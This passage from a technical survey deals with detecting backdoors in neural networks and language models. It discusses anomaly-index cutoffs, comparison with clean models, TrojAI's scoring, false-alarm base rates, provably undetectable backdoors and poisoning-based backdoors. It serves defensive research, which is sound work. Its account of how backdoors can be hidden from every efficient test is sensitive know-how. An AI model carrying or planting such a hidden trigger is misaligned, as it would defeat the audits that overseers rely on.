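| 90 pairs of classes | 87% | 3.3 |
| 1,283 classes | almost 100% | 3.9 |

In a network with 1,283 classes, about 29 clean classes would fall below the cutoff by chance, which could explain the 23 false alarms in Wang and colleagues' scan of such a network. Real mask sizes are not independent or exactly normally distributed, and ten of them give only a rough estimate of the spread, so actual error rates may differ considerably from those in the table.

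Moving the cutoff doesn't always help. Qiu and colleagues tested eight pairs of networks, each with one clean and one backdoored network. A cutoff of 2 flagged both networks in two pairs and neither network in five others. Raising the cutoff would still miss those five backdoors, and lowering it would still flag the two clean networks.

Other researchers have chosen higher cutoffs. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, use 4. They study agents that play competitive games, where the trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent. Their method trains an opponent to provoke the suspect agent into playing badly. For one type of agent, a simulated ant, it counts the opponent's moves as a trigger if the suspect's losses afterwards exceed

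median + 4 × 1.4826 × median absolute deviation,

where both medians come from 500 runs against an inactive opponent. They repeat the training from many random starting conditions, and a single success is enough to classify the agent as backdoored. Over 500 attempts, a cutoff of 2 would flag nearly every clean agent even if its losses varied only by chance, while a cutoff of 4 would flag about 1.6%. In their experiments, the method correctly classified all 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents of each type.

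Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, use a cutoff of 7 median absolute deviations. They calculate a score for every ordered pair of classes, because some backdoors send each class to a different target and then no single class stands out. They chose 7 because it easily caught all the backdoored pairs in their experiments, so those experiments cannot show how well it would work on new models. If they left out the factor 1.4826, their cutoff corresponds to 4.7 on the anomaly index.

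These cutoffs are hard to compare because they apply to different scores. Li, Xiang and colleagues use the reciprocal of the size of the change as one of their scores. Taking reciprocals of the ten mask sizes in the example leaves the classes in the same order of suspicion but raises the index from 10.7 to 53. A cutoff of 7 on one score may therefore be less strict than a cutoff of 2 on another.

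### Comparing with clean models

An auditor needs other models for comparison when the suspect model writes free text, because such a model has no short list of classes to compare. Khilar takes the suspect model's highest z over all tokens and scanned sites, and flags the model if that value exceeds the highest from a few clean models. These clean models were not used to calculate the means and standard deviations in z.

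A fixed cutoff such as z = 4 would not work, because clean models' scores ranged from 0.9 at one site to 14.7 at another. Even if z were normally distributed, the largest of 49,152 independent values would typically be about 4. The standard deviations are also rough, because they come from ten pairings of only five models. Khilar tried dividing each site's scores by the highest clean score there, but this made the trigger harder to find, because the sites with high clean scores also tended to have the strongest trigger signal.

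Using the highest clean score as the cutoff has a simple consequence. If a new clean model comes from the same population as m held-out clean models, it is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1. Its chance of exceeding all the others is therefore

1 / (m + 1).

Khilar had only one held-out clean Qwen model, which implies a false-alarm rate of 50% for new clean Qwen models. Lowering the rate to 1% would require 99 held-out clean models.

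The rule flagged every backdoored model in Khilar's tests, but it also flagged two of six clean models, which scored 5% and 6% above the cutoff. Khilar had trained those two at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so the earlier clean models were a poor guide to what was normal for them. Khilar then rescaled each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models before calculating the scores. This removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test.

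None of the six clean models caused a false alarm, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%. The gap between clean and backdoored models was also narrower on some architectures. Backdoored SmolLM2 models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the cutoff, but the lowest backdoored Qwen model scored only 1.34 times the cutoff. An auditor who downloads a model may not know its learning rate. Rescaling corrects only for the size of the weight changes, so other training differences could still cause false alarms.

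Clean models trained from random starting weights vary more than clean fine-tunes of one base model, which makes them a less useful reference. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's evaluators trained models from scratch whenever they could, partly for this reason. In one image round, the adjustable settings allowed about 900 million combinations, and the evaluators analysed about 300 models. A reference set of that size covers very few of the ways an honest developer might train a model.

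### From cross-entropy to ROC-AUC

TrojAI's detectors had to return a probability that each model contained a trojan. At first, the evaluators ranked them by cross-entropy. If p is the probability that a detector gives to the correct verdict on a model, then

cross-entropy = average of −log p.

A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. In the earlier rounds, the teams had to get down to half of that, 0.345. Justified confidence improves the score, and confident mistakes make it much worse, as four made-up detectors show.

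| Correct verdicts out of 100 | Confidence in every verdict | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 99.9% | 0.346 |
| 95 | 95% | 0.199 |
| 90 | 90% | 0.325 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.693 |

The detector in the top row narrowly misses the target, although it makes half as many mistakes as the one with 90 correct verdicts. It would pass easily if it reported 95% confidence in the same verdicts. Reese and colleagues say the early detectors were often right but poorly calibrated, meaning their probabilities did not match their accuracy. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting these probabilities and soon learned to avoid values near 0 and 1.

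The programme therefore switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. This let teams concentrate on telling clean models from backdoored ones, but it removed the incentive to provide a usable cutoff. A detector that gives every clean model 0.8 and every backdoored one 0.9 has a perfect ROC-AUC, but an auditor who rejects every model scoring above 0.5 would reject the clean ones too. For a later analysis of the detectors, the evaluators required a good score on both measures.

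ROC-AUC also averages over all false-alarm rates, most of which are too high for screening. The next table assumes that the scores of clean and backdoored models are normally distributed with the same spread.

| ROC-AUC | Backdoors detected at 1% false alarms | Backdoors detected at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |

Many of the best trigger-inversion results in TrojAI were between 0.91 and 0.96. If their scores followed this pattern, an auditor who could accept a false alarm rate of only 1% would have missed at least about half of the backdoored models.

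### Detectors that fit one round

A detector can also learn peculiarities of the models it was developed on. To check for this, TrojAI's evaluators ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. Another team's did well only on round 4. The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team's detectors improved over time. Those from round 2 worked poorly on round 4, but some from round 4 also did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3.

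All three rounds used the same task, so an auditor with a different kind of model should expect a larger drop. Reese and colleagues report that moving a technique from images to text took the teams a lot of extra work.

The evaluators also looked for overfitting within round 4. They gave the teams one set of models for training and kept two hidden, one for scoring submissions and one in reserve. Three early submissions from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers scored very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it met the round's target. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, which might have let them tune their detectors to the scoring set. The evaluators found no sign of this in the teams they examined, whose detectors did about as well on the reserve set.

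In some later rounds, the evaluators released only one clean and one poisoned model for training. That is closer to an auditor's position, but a single clean model gives almost no information about how much clean models vary.

### One backdoored model in a thousand

If backdoors are rare, most flagged models may be clean, just as most flagged tokens may not be triggers if triggers are rare. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it flags 90 of the 100 backdoored ones and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models, or about 8%, have a backdoor.

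The general rule is

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate).

Here the odds that the model has a backdoor rise from 1:999 to about 1:11. The table shows how often a flag is right if the detection rate stays at 90%.

| False-alarm rate | One model in 1,000 backdoored | Half of models backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 90% |
| 1% | 8% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 99.9% |

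About half of TrojAI's models had trojans, so the right-hand column describes that competition. The middle column may be closer to what an auditor encounters. The same rule shows how misleading the usual reading of the anomaly index can be. Suppose the index exceeds 2 in every backdoored ten-class model and in 21% of clean ones. The probability that a flagged model is backdoored is then 83% if half of all models are backdoored, and 0.5% if one in 1,000 is.

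Screening therefore requires a very low false-alarm rate. By the bound for zero events, ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Bullwinkel and colleagues' 13 clean models could not rule out a rate of 20%. At that rate, if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct.

A second test can help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, a model flagged by both has an 89% probability of being backdoored. Independence is doubtful, though, because a natural vulnerability in a clean model could cause both tests to flag it.

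A model that passes the original test has about a one in 9,900 chance of being backdoored, down from one in 1,000 before the test. This tenfold reduction assumes that the detector would catch 90% of the backdoors that real attackers use, which researchers cannot establish by testing it on their own backdoors.

### Models that seem abnormal

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues conclude from tests on a few hundred backdoored language models that it is hard to recover the trigger consistently but easy to see that something is wrong with these models.

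The evidence comes from how easily random tokens jailbreak these models and from ordinary benchmarks. The backdoored models had nearly the same accuracy as clean fine-tunes on three standard tests. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the difference ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points.

Looking inside the models for the attacker's goal was less useful. Hughes and colleagues measured the size of the direction associated with refusing requests in each layer. In three of the six models, it was slightly smaller in the middle layers of the backdoored versions, but the difference was too small to use as a detector. A search based on their score for separating triggers from jailbreaks recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient-based searches. Hughes and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for deciding whether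 a model has a backdoor, so we cannot use these figures to calculate the probability that a flagged model has one.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Their first reason is that ordinary instructions such as "Respond Spanish:" also change a model's behaviour, so a search for any large change would find many harmless examples. Their second is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. That claim is too general, because Khilar found traces of triggers in the weights without knowing the target behaviour.

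They add that a developer would probably notice the side effects of such crude fine-tuning and never release the model. If so, the backdoors that matter most may lack the abnormalities that make these ones easy to notice.

### Undetectable backdoors

Cryptographers have asked whether a backdoor can be hidden from every possible test. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to keep a secret way to get any application approved by slightly changing its details.

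They compare the models that honest training produces with the models that the company's procedure produces. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model)

is negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. In an auditor's terms, the detection rate of any such test is practically the same as its false-alarm rate, and its ROC-AUC is practically 0.5.

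The results depend on what the auditor can see and on which mathematical problems are hard. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) later proved a stronger form of undetectability for a different class of networks.

| Result | What the auditor sees | Models covered | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Only answers to queries | Any classifier | Nobody can efficiently forge digital signatures |
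| Goldwasser and colleagues | All weights and the training data | Models trained on random Fourier features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | All weights and the training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Finding certain sparse patterns in random data is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights | Deep feedforward networks that meet three conditions | None about computing power |

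In the results where the auditor sees the weights, the attacker must control the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client could supply these numbers or require the company training the model to prove it generated them honestly, although the proofs would add a lot of computation.

Bogdanov and colleagues require that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the remaining layers never stretch or shrink differences by more than a limited factor, and that the inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about

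ε = √(m/n),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Total variation distance is the largest possible gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate of any test, however much computing power it uses. If ε were 0.1, a test with 1% false alarms could detect at most 11% of the backdoored models, and no test could have a ROC-AUC above 0.595.

This backdoor lets the trainer take any input and find a very different one that gets almost the same output, rather than using a trigger to switch on a target behaviour. The trainer could use it to hide something from a system that compares images. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such pairs. Honestly trained models also contain them, so finding one wouldn't prove tampering, even for an auditor with unlimited computing power.

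None of the results in the table covers an ordinary language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to some language models, using the same definition of undetectability. Bogdanov and colleagues note that this work needs indistinguishability obfuscation, a very inefficient way of scrambling programs so that those with the same behaviour look alike. Even its honest models have to contain scrambled programs. Bogdanov and colleagues also mention a 2026 result for pre-trained image classifiers.

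The theorems show that some backdoors would pass every efficient test, but not how often attackers use them. An auditor can still calculate how much such backdoors would matter by assuming a frequency. Suppose again that one model in 1,000 is backdoored and that the detector catches 90% of ordinary backdoors, but that half of all backdoors are undetectable and are flagged only 1% of the time, as clean models are. A model that passes then has about one chance in 1,800 of being backdoored, compared with one in 9,900 if all backdoors were ordinary.

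### Checking one input at a time

An auditor who cannot decide whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to decide whether a particular input activates one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some class F. The functions answer 0 or 1.
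2. Chance selects an input x* from the distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best guaranteed probability of winning is

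max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε)).

VC(F) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. Θ means up to a constant factor. If VC(F) is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in 100,000, the defender's chance of error is on the order of 1%.

The bound favours the defender when the backdoor affects few inputs. The defender learns from the function's outputs on random inputs and predicts its output on the suspicious one. Since the backdoored function f* rarely differs from the original f, the random inputs probably include none with altered outputs, and the prediction reflects f's output. The defender repeats this several times and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the actual output.

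The trigger must be random because attackers who could choose f after seeing x* could start with a function that already treats x* as special and remove this exception to get f*. The defender might then be unable to tell which function had been altered. Christiano and colleagues show that letting attackers choose f this way can reduce the defender to guessing even when the VC dimension is 1.

A defender with limited computing power can defend any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, as well as some classes that no efficient algorithm can learn. But if indistinguishability obfuscation and certain other cryptographic tools exist, no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits, a class that includes most practical computations.

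The VC dimension of a neural network can grow with its number of parameters, so the formula may give no useful guarantee for a model with billions of parameters unless the backdoor affects an extremely small share of inputs. The guarantee also requires the defender to receive the triggered input, so it would support monitoring a model in use but would not let an auditor certify the model beforehand.

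### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

Most backdoors in this field come from poisoned training examples, so the attacker doesn't choose the weights directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that the rule separating triggers from other inputs therefore can't be kept secret. The model has to learn that rule during training, so a defender with similar examples can learn it too.

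The proof is short. Let S be the attacker's labelled examples, and let B(model, x) be 1 if the backdoor activates on input x. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a learned version of the attacker's rule. Its error rate is at most the larger of two numbers: the share of triggers on which the backdoor fails and the share of other inputs on which it activates. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can run the same training and get a rule about as accurate. Conversely, if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, poisoning cannot install it.

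Kaneko assumes that information about the rule enters training only through the labels, and that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will operate. The defender is assumed to have the weights, know the training procedure, and hold labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues fall outside this setting because the attacker in that work controls more than the labels.

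The theorem depends most on its last assumption, that the defender has thousands of inputs correctly labelled as triggers. A defender who has these already knows that there is a backdoor. Kaneko acknowledges that the theorem concerns reconstructing the rule, and that detecting a backdoor is a separate problem.

Kaneko tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on lists of 16 numbers. In the easy case, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. With 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models separated new triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85 to 93%. In the hard case, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The models fitted 82 to 87% of their training examples, but neither attacker nor defender did better than chance on new inputs.

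In another experiment, closer to an auditor's position, a backdoor activated only if the prompt contained all of k chosen strings. Kaneko used PICCOLO, one of TrojAI's trigger-inversion methods, to propose likely triggers, then labelled each input by whether the backdoored model gave the target reply. The defender needed no examples from the attacker but had to know the target reply. For one or two strings, these labels worked as well as perfect ones. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.
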